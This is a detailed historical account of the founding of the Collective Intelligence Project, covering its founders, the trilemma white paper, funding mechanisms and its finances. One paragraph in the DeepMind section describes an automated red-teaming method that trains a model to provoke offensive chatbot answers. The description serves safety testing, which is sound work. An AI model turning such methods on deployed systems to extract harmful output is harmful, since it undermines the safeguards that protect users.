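# The Founding of the Collective Intelligence Project

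## What the founders did before 2023

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help steer powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Divya Siddarth, Saffron Huang and Jasmine Wang launched it publicly on 6 February 2023, after work that began in 2022. They define "collective intelligence" as a group's capacity to set shared goals and act on them. Under that definition, markets, votes and companies are all attempts at collective intelligence. Siddarth came to the idea through research on data and democratic institutions, and Huang came to it through engineering work at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Wang had worked on AI policy. All three took part in Verses, a collective that published manifestos about the internet.

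### Siddarth and the case against centralised AI

Siddarth earned a degree in computational decision analysis at Stanford in 2018, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's staff page. In a recorded OpenAI talk, *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), she said she had started out working on cybersecurity, activism, and whether technology makes political institutions less hierarchical. She worked on such questions in India for a few years, then on data cooperatives and pandemic policy, including contact tracing and public input on COVID measures. She concluded that countries had to improvise their coordination over vaccines because nobody had experimented enough beforehand, and she thought this was even more true of AI. This lesson from the pandemic recurs in CIP's plans.

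At Microsoft, Siddarth joined the Office of the Chief Technology Officer as Associate Political Economist and Social Technologist, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Divya Siddarth* profile. The economist Glen Weyl had the same title without "Associate", and UBC's *Glen Weyl* describes his job as advising Microsoft's senior leaders on macroeconomics, geopolitics and the future of technology. Weyl also founded and chaired the RadicalxChange Foundation, which later received grants on CIP's behalf. The movement around the foundation brings together activists, artists, entrepreneurs and researchers who want to use information technology and market mechanisms to make society richer and more equal.

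Siddarth also had a research post at RadicalxChange. Noema's author page, *Divya Siddarth*, also lists Siddarth as research director at Metagov, a nonprofit that studies how online communities govern themselves, and as a visiting fellow at Indiana University's Ostrom Workshop, which studies how communities manage shared resources. These profiles all date from after CIP's founding, so they are poor evidence of when each post began. But the RadicalxChange and Microsoft ties go back to 2021, when Siddarth and Weyl both listed them as affiliations on a paper they wrote with five others.

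*How AI Fails Us* (2021) attacked what it called "actually existing AI", meaning AI as the leading laboratories then funded and imagined it. Siddarth wrote the paper with Acemoglu, Danielle Allen, Kate Crawford, James Evans, Michael Jordan and Weyl, a group that included economists, a political theorist and one of the best-known researchers in machine learning. They found two aims in the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, to outperform people and to build machines that work without them. They argued that together these aims concentrate money and decisions in the hands of a few engineers.

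Their objection to AI that competes with people was mainly economic. According to figures they took from Acemoglu's earlier work, technology created new tasks for workers about as fast as it removed old ones between 1947 and 1987. After 1987, it removed tasks faster than it created them. They argued that a machine far below human level at a task replaces no one, while one far above it greatly increases output. A machine that roughly matches a worker replaces the worker but adds little output, so a laboratory that aims for human parity is aiming for the least useful level of ability. They did not object to powerful systems as such, and they praised DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, because it did something that people are bad at and medical scientists need.

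They argued against autonomy on the grounds that intelligence belongs to societies more than to single minds, since people progressed slowly until they had institutions for communicating and remembering together. A machine that pursues a numerical target on its own also runs into Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimises for it. They argued against centralisation by comparing it to Soviet planning, saying that a small team of engineers cannot see what a whole society needs from AI, just as planners in Moscow could not see the details on which their plans depended.

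Siddarth and colleagues proposed "digital plurality" as an alternative, in which many cooperating approaches complement people, let them help set goals and build on one another. Their main examples were Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy. They declined to name one correct path because doing so would repeat the fault they were criticising.

The Soviet comparison is looser than it looks. A planning ministry allocates a country's steel and labour, whereas a company with a general-purpose model sells access to it, and millions of users decide what to do with it. The paper also called the laboratories' vision "theoretically unpersuasive and even implausible", a judgment that looks weaker now that general-purpose models have kept improving by much the same route. But the concern about concentrated power does not depend on the technology failing. If the systems work, it matters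 more who directs them, and CIP carried this part of the argument forward. The paper also warned that work on ethics and safety could do harm if it made the dominant approach look respectable. That warning applies to CIP as well, since it worked with OpenAI from 2023.

### The tools of the RadicalxChange circle

Siddarth's colleagues used the term "plural technology" for fairly specific mechanisms, and the founders drew on several of them in CIP's white paper. The one closest to her early work is the data cooperative, in which people pool data about themselves and decide together who may use it and on what terms. One person's data is worth almost nothing to a company that trains models, so that person has no bargaining power. A cooperative of a hundred thousand members has some because they can withhold their data together, unless the company can find similar data elsewhere.

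Polis is an online tool where people write short statements and vote on other people's. They can agree, disagree or pass, but they cannot reply, which removes the usual way arguments start. The software groups participants who vote similarly, then looks for statements with strong support in every group. Suppose one group has 700 people and another has 300. A statement that everyone in the larger group supports and everyone in the smaller one rejects gets 70 percent of the vote. A statement that 65 percent of each group supports gets fewer votes but is a better candidate for common ground. Developers in Seattle built Polis, and much of its reputation comes from public consultations in Taiwan.

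Liquid democracy lets people vote directly or pass their vote to someone they trust, and they can take it back. Delegates can also pass on the votes they receive, so if Ana gives her vote to Ben, and Ben gives both votes to Chen, Chen casts three. This lets people with little time rely on better-informed friends without electing anyone for a fixed term. But popular delegates can collect so many votes that a few of them decide everything, and the right to withdraw a vote offers little protection if nobody watches what the delegates do.

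Quadratic funding, which Weyl worked out with Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the economist Zoë Hitzig, is a rule for sharing out matching money among projects. It favours projects with many small donors over projects with a few large ones. If c₁ to cₙ are the gifts to a project, the project receives

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and a matching pool pays the difference between this total and the gifts themselves. A hundred gifts of $1 have square roots that add up to 100, so the project receives $10,000, of which $9,900 is match. One gift of $100 has a square root of 10 and yields $100, with no match at all. Four gifts of $25 come out in between, at $400. Multiplying out the square shows where the match comes from: each pair of donors adds twice the square root of the product of their gifts. A hundred donors form 4,950 pairs, and at $1 each every pair adds $2.

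The quadratic rule uses square roots, rather than another formula that rewards having many donors, to counter free riding. People give too little to things that benefit everyone, because each donor pays the whole cost of a gift and enjoys only a share of the benefit. Under the rule, an extra dollar from donor i raises the project's total by (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ dollars. A self-interested donor keeps giving until that increase is worth exactly one dollar to them. At that point, the value donor i places on one more dollar of funding equals √cᵢ/(√c₁ + … + √cₙ). These fractions add up to 1 across all donors, so funding stops at the level economists call efficient, where one more dollar would bring the whole group a dollar's worth of benefit.

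The proof assumes the pool can cover every match in full. Actual pools are limited, so organisers commonly scale every match down by the same factor. If the matches in a funding round add up to ten times the money available, the project with a hundred $1 donors gets $990 on top of its $100 in gifts. It still does far better than the project with one rich backer, but the efficiency result no longer holds.

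Cheating is the bigger problem. One person who opens a hundred accounts and gives $1 from each can turn $100 into $10,000. A hundred real people can do the same if they agree to give $1 each to a project that shares out the match among them. The rule therefore needs a reliable way to tell people apart and some way to discount gifts from people acting as a bloc.

### Huang at Harvard and DeepMind

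Huang grew up in New Zealand and studied applied mathematics at Harvard, with government as a secondary field, graduating in 2020. In Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile*, she said that a 2019 student trip to Peru to look at the effects of illegal mining on the Amazon convinced her that technical remedies achieve little without political will. She became interested in AI at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, where she researched what simulations with AI can teach about human society. She interned at the British Foreign Office and at DeepMind, which then hired her as a research engineer.

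Huang's personal website lists four papers from her time at DeepMind. Two are about building language models, and she was one of many authors on each. The first, from 2021, presented Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and examined which abilities improve with size. The second presented a model connected to a database of trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model looks up similar passages as it writes, so it can store less in its parameters.

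Her part in the third, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), is easier to identify. The team used one model to write test questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. In one version, they trained the question-writing model by rewarding it whenever it provoked such an answer. A model trained on that reward alone tends to repeat one provocation that works, so they added a penalty for straying too far from the model's original way of writing. Huang helped write the training code, analysed how varied the questions were and examined the tests that ran as whole conversations.

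Someone has to decide what counts as offensive in a test of this kind. The fourth project dealt more directly with who should choose an AI system's values, though its results were not published until 2023. It used the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant in a game, and some did so without knowing whether they would start with an advantage. Those who did not know more often wanted the assistant to help whoever was worst off. This project is the closest Huang's work at DeepMind came to what CIP later tried to do.

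She also worked on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment and may cooperate or compete. Her publication list has no paper on the subject. She later told Scott, in *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input*, that multi-agent simulations might let people compare designs for an organisation before building one.

Her idea of collective intelligence came from the same place. She told Scott that researchers at DeepMind judged an agent's intelligence by whether it behaves in ways that further its goals, not only by what it knows. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab, had helped to formalise this view years earlier by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Huang applied the same test to groups, so a group that pools its information well but cannot act on it fails. In the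 OpenAI talk, she gave climate change as an example of such a failure.

An engineer can give a single program its goal, but a group has to form one from its members' conflicting aims. Huang therefore divided CIP's work into two parts: finding out and combining what people value, and then designing institutions that act on the result.

Siddarth and her co-authors had rewritten DeepMind's motto, "Solve intelligence", as "Solve central planning". Like DeepMind, they accepted that most definitions of intelligence come down to solving problems and pursuing ends, but they disagreed with the laboratory about where that capacity is found. Huang, who came from DeepMind, had reached much the same answer as they had.

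### Wang, Verses and the Declaration

Less information is available about Wang's earlier career. *Jasmine Wang*, a biography from the publisher Sounds True, describes a technologist and philosopher who held a Thiel Fellowship in 2020 and had worked with OpenAI, Microsoft Research, the Partnership on AI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and an AI institute in Montreal. A bibliography also titled *Jasmine Wang* includes a 2019 paper on how developers should release language models, and two papers from 2020 and 2021 on how developers can support promises of responsible conduct with evidence that outsiders can check. Neither page mentions CIP, and a bibliography can combine work by people who share a name, so only the name, the years and the subject link these pages to CIP's Wang.

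For *Verses, Artifacts, and the Collective Mandate*, Casey interviewed seven members of Verses, including all three of CIP's founders. Wang told him that the project came together when Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Within days the group had written a "Declaration of the Interdependence of Cyberspace". It reworked the 1996 manifesto in which the internet activist John Perry Barlow told governments to leave the online world alone. Dozens of people contributed text or comments.

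Barlow addressed governments, while the new version from Verses addressed any corporate or political power that dominates the internet. The Verses writers shared his support for free speech and also wanted the freedom to design, govern and own the places where people speak. Readers could sign with a cryptocurrency wallet or "fork" the text by publishing an altered version, which the site would link below the original.

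The title had a precedent in Siddarth's circle. *The Declaration(s) of the Interdependence of Cyberspace* (De Filippi, Ortiz Freuler and Tan, 2020) announced a RadicalxChange workshop on whether the internet needed a new story about its governance, though nothing shows that the Verses writers took the phrase from there. The format appealed to others. A member of the forum of Gitcoin, a platform known for quadratic funding, planned a "verses-style" essay in *Practical Pluralism Essay Draft (req for feedback)* and asked for help reusing the signing software.

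Siddarth joined after the Declaration. She told Casey that she saw promise in the democratic experiments of "Web3", the movement to rebuild online services on blockchains, but worried that its enthusiasts had given too little thought to who would hold power. Huang complained that people in Web3 discussed politics in the abstract and seldom showed how to use the tools. Another member, Raymond Zhong, said that a group wanting to stay open to its community had few legal or organisational models to copy, because most came from finance. CIP's founders later faced a similar problem when they asked what kind of company should develop AI.

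Huang told Scott that she and Siddarth joined forces because they were "thinking about similar things from slightly different angles". Huang felt that discussion of AI neglected its political economy, and Siddarth wanted to apply mechanisms such as quadratic funding to powerful technologies in general. Harvard's profile of Huang dates the founding to September 2022, the same month Siddarth began a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute. Siddarth said in the OpenAI talk that she left Microsoft when the project started, but the biography printed beside the talk still listed her job there. Huang's account leaves out Wang, who wrote the launch announcement with her and Siddarth.

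In 2022, Huang and Siddarth examined how language models affect the "digital commons", the stock of online material that everyone draws on and adds to. Companies train models on this material, and the models can then flood the commons with poor text. Huang and Siddarth considered a data dividend, a payment to the people whose writing had gone into the training data, but noted that many of those people are anonymous, so nobody knows whom to pay. They turned instead to how a community might govern the commons as a whole.

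## The February 2023 launch and the white paper

CIP had its name at least four months before its founders announced the organisation. In September 2022, Siddarth was on the programme of Unfinished Live, a technology conference in New York, and her speaker page listed her as "Founder, Collective Intelligence Project" and a political economist at Microsoft. The page gives the dates 21 to 24 September without a year, but Unfinished Live's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) gives the year. Harvard SEAS dates Huang's co-founding of CIP to the same month.

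In December, Siddarth and Huang presented the project at a Harvard workshop where the security specialist Bruce Schneier had asked 48 people to imagine designing a government from scratch. Schneier's notes, posted a week later as *Recreating Democracy* (2022), describe Huang as being at DeepMind "and launching Collective Intelligence Project". The public launch came on Monday 6 February 2023, when Siddarth, Huang and Wang wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they were launching CIP "via publishing our whitepaper today" and asked readers to share the news that day. September 2022 is therefore the best date for the founding and February 2023 for the launch, though some later accounts treat the two as one event. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023), for example, dates the founding to "earlier this year".

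The number of founders also depends on the source. The launch post names three, Siddarth, Huang and Wang. Andresen, writing for OpenAI's forum on 29 September 2023, named only Siddarth and Huang, and TIME did the same in 2024. Huang's biography at the Knight First Amendment Institute mentions "her co-founder" in the singular, and the Collective Intelligence Project's team page listed the same two in December 2026. None of these four sources mentions Wang, and no public statement explains or dates the change.

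### The mission and the two texts of the white paper

The launch post stated CIP's aim: "Our mission is to direct technological development towards the collective good." CIP's team page still carried that sentence in December 2026. The white paper called the organisation "an incubator for new governance models for transformative technology", meaning advances that are highly likely to alter society significantly. The founders' examples were birth control, air travel and the internet. AI was central to the plan, but the founders also wanted better ways to govern bioengineering, satellites and finance on blockchains. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) later described it as a "nonprofit R&D lab", and Mozilla Data Collective's profile, *Collective Intelligence Project*, is about building "democratic infrastructure" for AI.

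The Collective Intelligence Project's white paper survives in two versions, a PDF and an online version. Quotations here come from the online version unless noted. The PDF differs in small ways. It calls one partner, a new discussion platform, Narwhal, while the online version calls it SpeakEasy. Both describe the platform as co-founded by The Atlantic and the Emerson Collective, so it probably changed its name. The online version also omits the AI Objectives Institute, which the PDF lists as a partner in designing a new kind of company. The launch post uses the name Narwhal, so the PDF is probably closer to what readers saw on 6 February.

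### The transformative technology trilemma

A few people decide how a powerful technology develops, at least early on, but its effects reach nearly everyone. The founders thought people debating how to govern such technologies had settled into three camps. Each camp assumes, openly or not, that society must give up one of three goals: progress (advancing technological capabilities), participation (public input and self-determination) or safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). CIP calls this the transformative technology trilemma. Huang had already used the name at the workshop, with "agency" in place of participation.

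A trilemma usually means that three things cannot all hold at once. In economics, for example, a country that fixes its exchange rate and lets money cross its borders freely cannot also set its own interest rates, because investors would exploit any gap between its rates and those abroad. CIP's trilemma has no such mechanism. The founders thought the three camps behave as if the three goals exclude one another, but did not think the goals actually do.

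The first camp, which the founders called "capitalist acceleration", gives up safety for progress. Companies develop technology for profit, and the public takes part only as customers and investors. Examples were venture-funded startups working on biotechnology or artificial general intelligence, private schemes to cool the planet, and unregulated finance on blockchains. The founders credited this path with decentralised decisions and investment in advances such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but a startup could use CRISPR to edit a pathogen. The founders also worried about AI because markets direct effort towards profit and leave out whatever has no price, while an AI system that maximises a reward leaves out whatever the reward doesn't cover. If market forces also determine the reward, nothing corrects either omission, and they thought the outcome could be catastrophic.

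"Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation for safety. Its supporters would let only a few states, companies or individuals develop dangerous technologies, because they consider public involvement too slow, too risky or likely to produce worse decisions. The founders cited the Chinese Communist Party's response to Covid and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis". They granted that central control may make it easier to coordinate against a pandemic, but pointed to the protests over China's zero-Covid policy and its sudden reversal, central planners' poor record of gathering the information they need, and the injustice of autocracy itself. The PDF's table of contents mistakenly has "for progress" instead of "for safety", the wording in both the section heading and the online version.

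The third path, "shared stagnation", gives up progress for participation. The founders associated it with people who distrust technology, worry about climate change, inequality and discrimination, and want more direct democracy and local production. Their methods range from regulation and antitrust, such as recent EU policy, to calls for halting investment in technology and for "degrowth", a deliberate shrinking of the economy. The founders saw merit in measures that protect privacy and spread wealth, but thought this path led to too little investment in nuclear power, public health and medicines, and too little interest in problems that need international bodies or large-scale production.

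### Whether all three goals can be met together

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has stated its answer in stronger and weaker forms. In a short summary of its purpose, it held that collective flourishing "requires all three" goals and that research would let society advance them simultaneously. Harvard's profile of Huang similarly says that policy does not have to sacrifice any of them. Huang was milder in her workshop talk, later published in *Generative AI and Democracy @ iWORD 2022* (Huang 2022), where she asked for systems that "don't overly trade off" the three. The white paper is somewhere in between. It proposes "a fourth path" that serves all three goals, but adds that "when trade-offs must be made" they should rest on actual outcomes and good information about what people want, "not preconceived assumptions". The founders therefore accepted that trade-offs arise but objected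 to settling them in advance.

That weaker claim is hard to dispute, but the white paper offers little evidence for the stronger one. Its two main working examples are Taiwan's use of Polis in preparing legislation and Gitcoin's use of quadratic funding to pay for public goods. Both suggest that large groups can reach usable decisions. They don't test whether participation reduces safety or speed, because neither involved a technology that could kill thousands of people if the group chose badly, or a developer racing a rival to release a product. The founders more or less conceded this, writing that many mechanisms looked promising in theory but "lack the empirical data" to show how well they work in different settings. They promised in the subtitle to solve the trilemma, but in the text they proposed experiments to find out whether it can be solved.

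In her workshop talk *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*, however, Siddarth (2022) praised one of her favourite cases, the process behind an algorithm that matches donor kidneys to patients. It involved independent experts, outside auditors and deliberative panels, and took ten years. She concluded that most decisions about AI cannot wait that long, and proposed using language models to summarise opinions, translate between groups and draft statements that many people could accept. This might well reduce the time and effort that participation takes. It would also make the public's judgment of AI depend partly on AI, and a model that summarises opinions badly could distort the result meant to guide it.

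Participation and safety can also conflict in a way that a faster process would not fix. Suppose a laboratory asks the public whether to release a biology model, and the case against release is that the model gives instructions for making a pathogen. Citizens cannot fully check the danger without seeing instructions that nobody should circulate. A small panel with security clearance could check it, but the panel would then be making the decision instead of the public.

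The founders described the three camps only partly fairly. They gave each camp credit for something but quoted none of its members, so it is hard to tell who believes that one of the goals must be given up. Bostrom comes closest to being a named member, and they misdescribed his idea when they wrote that it "advocates for total global surveillance". His hypothesis is that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless the world becomes far better at policing and coordination. He took surveillance seriously as a remedy but also discussed its dangers, which is quite different from the Chinese government's Covid policy.

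Actual institutions often fit more than one camp or none. OpenAI fits both the first and the second, because it had taken large investments to build AI quickly but had also kept its strongest models behind an interface, partly for safety. A legislator can want audits of algorithms without wanting less technology, and CIP itself favoured audits. Air travel, which the founders listed as a transformative technology, became both common and very safe under specialist regulators in democratic countries. Passengers had little direct say, but elected legislatures could overrule the regulators, so the system was not "authoritarian". This example supports CIP's position, because progress and safety rose together. It also suggests that fairly ordinary institutions can sometimes manage a transformative technology, a possibility the white paper overlooks because it focuses on new ones.

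At the workshop, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig asked the panel what power would steer such interventions away from whatever the business model favours, a question the trilemma does not address. According to Schneier's notes, Siddarth replied that they had no "radically new answers to how you shift power". Her talk had called for experiments with ways of deciding together and for coalitions that could stand up to capital and monopoly. The white paper contains many experiments but very little on coalitions beyond an invitation to like-minded projects. Better methods of consultation do not by themselves prevent a company from consulting the public and then ignoring the result.

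### What CIP planned to do

The founders drew a pipeline from funding to governance, which they called the "CI Stack", to show where people could make collective decisions about a technology. Siddarth had described an earlier version in a December talk, with three layers: the design of the technology, the governance of AI systems and companies, and the social institutions that determine what people build. She wanted people to share power at every layer. For instance, coalitions of people could bargain over the use of their data at the first layer, and AI companies could limit their investors' returns and give others a voice at the second. At the third, public matching funds could come with a say in what gets built. The white paper keeps most of these ideas but starts with two lines of work. They match the two steps Siddarth gave at the end of her talk, which were to let communities define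 what "good" means and then build systems to bring it about.

The first line of work is value elicitation, which means finding out and combining what a group believes, wants and values. Besides Polis and liquid democracy, the founders proposed prediction markets, quadratic voting (where each further vote on the same question costs more than the last) and citizens' assemblies with members chosen by lot. An organisation could also elect its board, or replace one director with a collective process. A standard objection from AI safety research is that nobody can say what "human values" are. Siddarth knew this objection and argued that laws, contracts, elections and markets already let people fight over values and reach decisions without one formula for all of humanity.

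The white paper's question for this work begins "Given a set of possible directions for technology deployment", so someone must first choose that set. If a company asks the public whether to release a model in March or in June, the public cannot answer "never", and whoever wrote the question keeps most of the power. An assembly that can add its own options has considerably more influence than one that ranks a company's list, even if both use the same software.

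The second line of work, remaking technology institutions, concerns the organisations that act on those values. The founders called the venture-funded startup the "default container" for new technology. They thought it suited companies that own little, grow fast and answer to few people, but was dangerous for infrastructure that a society depends on. They wanted to offer entrepreneurs and investors alternatives that drew on cooperatives, benefit corporations (companies with a legal duty to more than their shareholders), trusts that hold a company to a fixed purpose, and focused research organisations, which pursue one scientific goal for a limited time. The plan's only deadline was for "multiple implementations of these new structures in the next 18 months", which means by August 2024 if counted from the launch.

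"We prioritize pilots over papers", the founders wrote in the launch post. For value elicitation, the online white paper promised four projects:

- a citizens' assembly on how to align AI systems with a group's values, beginning with decisions about deploying language models
- strategies for using language models in public deliberation, with tests on SpeakEasy
- experiments with liquid democracy in recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see, beginning with content moderation
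- support for Polis, Talk to the City, the Consilience Project, RadicalxChange and New Public

The list for technology institutions was longer on research:

- designs for a "CI Corporation" and for the funding bodies to sustain it, including tests of startups with capped returns and the legal and licensing changes they need
- an academic workshop with the Cooperative AI Foundation on how AI could improve or create designs for human institutions
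- research with the office of the US congresswoman Sara Jacobs on governing generative models as a problem of the commons
- proposals for democratic financing, with tools that ranged from vouchers, auctions and bounties to public matching funds and audits

The founders also listed infrastructure for data intermediaries, a "Collective Intelligence Almanac" that would map the field and explain how to use its methods, a library of case studies, a list of open research questions and a programme of microgrants. They marked the last two as forthcoming. This was a great deal of work for three people, and only some of it consisted of pilots in the usual sense. The citizens' assembly, the deliberation tests and the liquid democracy experiments would each test a mechanism with participants and produce a result. Most of the institutional projects would produce designs or proposals that a company would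 then have to adopt.

### The CI Corporation and capped returns

The founders called the CI Corporation their "first pilot" and defined it as "a scalable, capped-returns model for technology development and deployment". A cap limits how much an investor can take out, usually as a multiple of the sum invested. For example, an investor who put in $10 million under a hypothetical cap of ten times would keep all of a $60 million return. If the return were $500 million, the investor would keep $100 million, and the remaining $400 million would go to someone else, such as a public fund or the people whose data trained the system. OpenAI had already set a cap of 100 times for its first investors in 2019. The white paper does not specify the multiple, who would receive the surplus, or who would decide on both.

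Those omissions matter because a venture fund relies on a few large successes to cover its losses, and a cap reduces the return from those successes. For example, if a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies, and 19 fail while one returns $500 million, the fund more than doubles its $200 million. Under a cap of ten times, it would get back $100 million and lose half its money. A cap of 50 times would let the fund keep the full $500 million but would leave nothing for the public in this example. The founders had some sense of the problem, since they wanted to mix philanthropic, public and private money, and donors do not need one large success to cover their losses.

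A cap also determines only who gets the money. Investors can accept a limit on their returns and keep every vote on the board, and a company can race just as hard to reach the cap as it would without one. To give the public a say, the CI Corporation would also have needed the first line of work, with a process for eliciting values that could bind its directors. Siddarth had hinted at this in December, when she suggested attaching governance rights to public matching funds, but the white paper does not work out the connection.

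### The appeal to effective altruists

The founders addressed their launch post to effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has given much attention to catastrophic risks from AI. They expected to find shared goals, useful skills and "productive worldview disagreements" among them. As common ground, they wrote that good decisions need deliberate design, and that neither adding public input nor trusting experts is enough. They also reframed several of the movement's priorities, including pandemics and technological catastrophe, as failures of collective intelligence.

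The founders gave less of the post to disagreement. They came closest in complaining that "we're over-reliant on just a few systems of value and risk", which is easy to read as a criticism of a movement that tends to compare causes on a common scale. They also offered the trilemma as a companion to "differential technological development", the idea of speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. That idea, which also goes back to Bostrom, concerns the order in which technologies should arrive, and CIP added the question of who decides the order. The founders then invited readers to join projects, propose pilots, especially with AI organisations, and help find funding.

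The few replies were friendly. One reader pointed out repeated passages, which the founders fixed. Others congratulated them or suggested contacting the Canonical Debate Lab, which was new to the founders, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, with which they were already planning a workshop for May. Another commenter, who considered institutional progress the most strategic cause, recommended Unite America, which works on depolarising reforms in US states. Nobody in the thread questioned the trilemma or defended Bostrom.

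## Money, legal structure and staff

In the February 2023 post launching CIP, Siddarth and colleagues wrote that an "FTX regrant" had funded them but that they were now unsure whether they could spend it. They wanted to raise at least $200,000 for a first round, and would need more than that for the microgrants they planned to give.

FTX was a large cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supplied most of the money for the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 amid a fraud that had cost its customers billions of dollars, and the fund's team resigned the same day (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*).

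According to the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program*, the fund gave selected outsiders a budget for regrants and paid for the projects they picked, hoping to find ideas that its own staff would miss. CIP's founders named neither the person who chose them nor the amount. *ftx grants*, a copied list of 112 awards that the fund had published by late July 2022, has no entry for CIP or any of its founders. The regrants on it range from $25,000 to $5 million, which is too wide a range to indicate the size of CIP's. CIP's absence is consistent with an award made after July, closer to its founding in September, but doesn't establish that timing because the list is incomplete. The fund had already made 262 grants and investments by June.

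After FTX collapsed, some grantees never received what the fund or its sister organisations had promised them. A Cambridge doctoral student whom Howcroft interviewed had to leave the university, and the newsroom ProPublica learned that most of a $5 million grant was on hold, as Fortune (2022) reported. CIP had received its money but might have to give it back. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order recipients to return payments made in the 90 days before a filing, in this case from 13 August 2022. If the regrant arrived around the time of CIP's founding, it fell inside that window. On 5 February 2023, the day before CIP's launch, FTX's new managers asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month and said they might sue those who refused.

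The managers mostly went after larger sums. Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report* relays an official finding that they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, and that their lawyers thought the smallest gifts would cost more to recover than they were worth. Many people with grants under $50,000 still received demand letters. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, and *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* advised grantees that they were probably safe unless they already faced a court complaint or had agreed to extend the deadline. CIP may have returned its regrant, kept it or reached a settlement. Its annual reviews for 2024 and 2025 do not mention the money.

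### Grants through the RadicalxChange Foundation

American foundations prefer to give to organisations that are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and CIP was not one in 2023. The usual solution is a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that signs the grant agreement, receives the money and is responsible for its charitable use, often for a fee of several percent. The sponsor can run the project as one of its own programmes, hiring the staff and paying the bills, or it can pass the money on as grants to a project that is a separate legal body. In the second case, the same money appears as income in both the sponsor's accounts and the project's.

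CIP's fiscal sponsor was the RadicalxChange Foundation, where Siddarth held a research post. CIP's annual report for 2024 thanks the foundation as "our fiscal sponsor", and funders' records support this. In June 2023 the Ford Foundation approved $100,000 of core support for CIP, to run until November 2024, and named RadicalxChange as the grantee. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, lists a $125,000 grant to RadicalxChange, approved on 1 December 2023. That entry does not mention CIP, but Cause IQ's *Radicalxchange Foundation*, a page of tax-filing data, describes the grant as support for CIP and its "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public deliberate on decisions about AI. Four days after approving the grant, Omidyar Network (2023) announced the assemblies as part of a $30 million programme on generative AI. CIP's grant was less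 than half a percent of that total.

In its 2024 annual report, the Collective Intelligence Project also thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, but did not state an amount.

Two other grants are harder to trace. On 19 October 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a recommendation of $150,000 for CIP's assemblies without naming the recipient organization. CIP did not yet have its own tax exemption, so the money probably went through a charity, most likely RadicalxChange. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, gave RadicalxChange $400,000. The grant description covers both CIP and a film project about Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, but Cause IQ does not show how the money was divided between them.

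The founders had asked for $200,000. By the end of 2023, Ford, Omidyar and the Future of Life Institute had committed a total of $375,000, not counting whatever part of the Founders Pledge grant was for CIP. The three grants were small enough that CIP would soon have to raise money again, and two were specifically for the assemblies. That gave the founders a financial reason to put the assemblies ahead of the white paper's other plans, such as the CI Corporation, for which no comparable grant is on record.

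### The separate nonprofit and its accounts

CIP obtained its own 501(c)(3) status in October 2024. Cause IQ lists CIP's formation year as 2024, which reflects its tax status rather than its earlier founding. Its registered address is in Encino, Los Angeles, but it opened an office in San Francisco's Japantown in 2024.

The largest recorded payment between the two organisations is $645,391, which RadicalxChange reported as a grant to CIP for "general support" in its return for 2023. It made up more than a third of RadicalxChange's expenses that year. It was not a new donation, because RadicalxChange, as sponsor, was passing on money from Ford, Omidyar and others. Adding it to the Ford, Omidyar and Founders Pledge grants, which come to $625,000, would give about $1.27 million, roughly double what donors may have given. The two amounts are close enough that they may be largely the same money,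 but this could be a coincidence, since part of the Founders Pledge money was for the film and some of the Omidyar money may have arrived after the year ended.

It is also unclear when the transfer reached CIP and whether it was in cash. For the year to August 2024, CIP filed only a short electronic notice, which the tax authority reserves for organisations that normally take in $50,000 or less. An organisation that had just received $645,391 would not ordinarily qualify. RadicalxChange may have recorded its own spending on CIP's behalf as a grant, or it may have booked the transfer in 2023 and paid it later. RadicalxChange reported no employees for 2023, so CIP's staff were probably not on its payroll, though it could have paid them as contractors.

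Aggregators of tax data list CIP's 2024 revenue as $1,908,186 and its expenses as $268,349. Funders' records do not confirm either total. By these figures, CIP ended the year with a surplus of about $1.64 million. If the revenue includes a late payment of the $645,391, only about $1.26 million was new money.

The reported expenses of $268,349 look too low for what CIP was doing. It made five hires in 2024, rented an office and ran a pilot survey of 1,200 people in 68 countries. Modest salaries for the new staff could have used up the whole amount even if they worked for only half the year. The most likely explanation is that RadicalxChange, CIP's sponsor, was still paying some of the costs. Ford's grant ran through RadicalxChange until November 2024, so it had CIP money to spend for most of the year. The return might also cover less than twelve months, as sometimes happens when an organisation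 changes its accounting year. Either way, the return doesn't reliably show what CIP cost to run, and the surplus is weak evidence that it was thrifty. Working out the full cost would require combined accounts for CIP and its sponsor.

### Staff and councils

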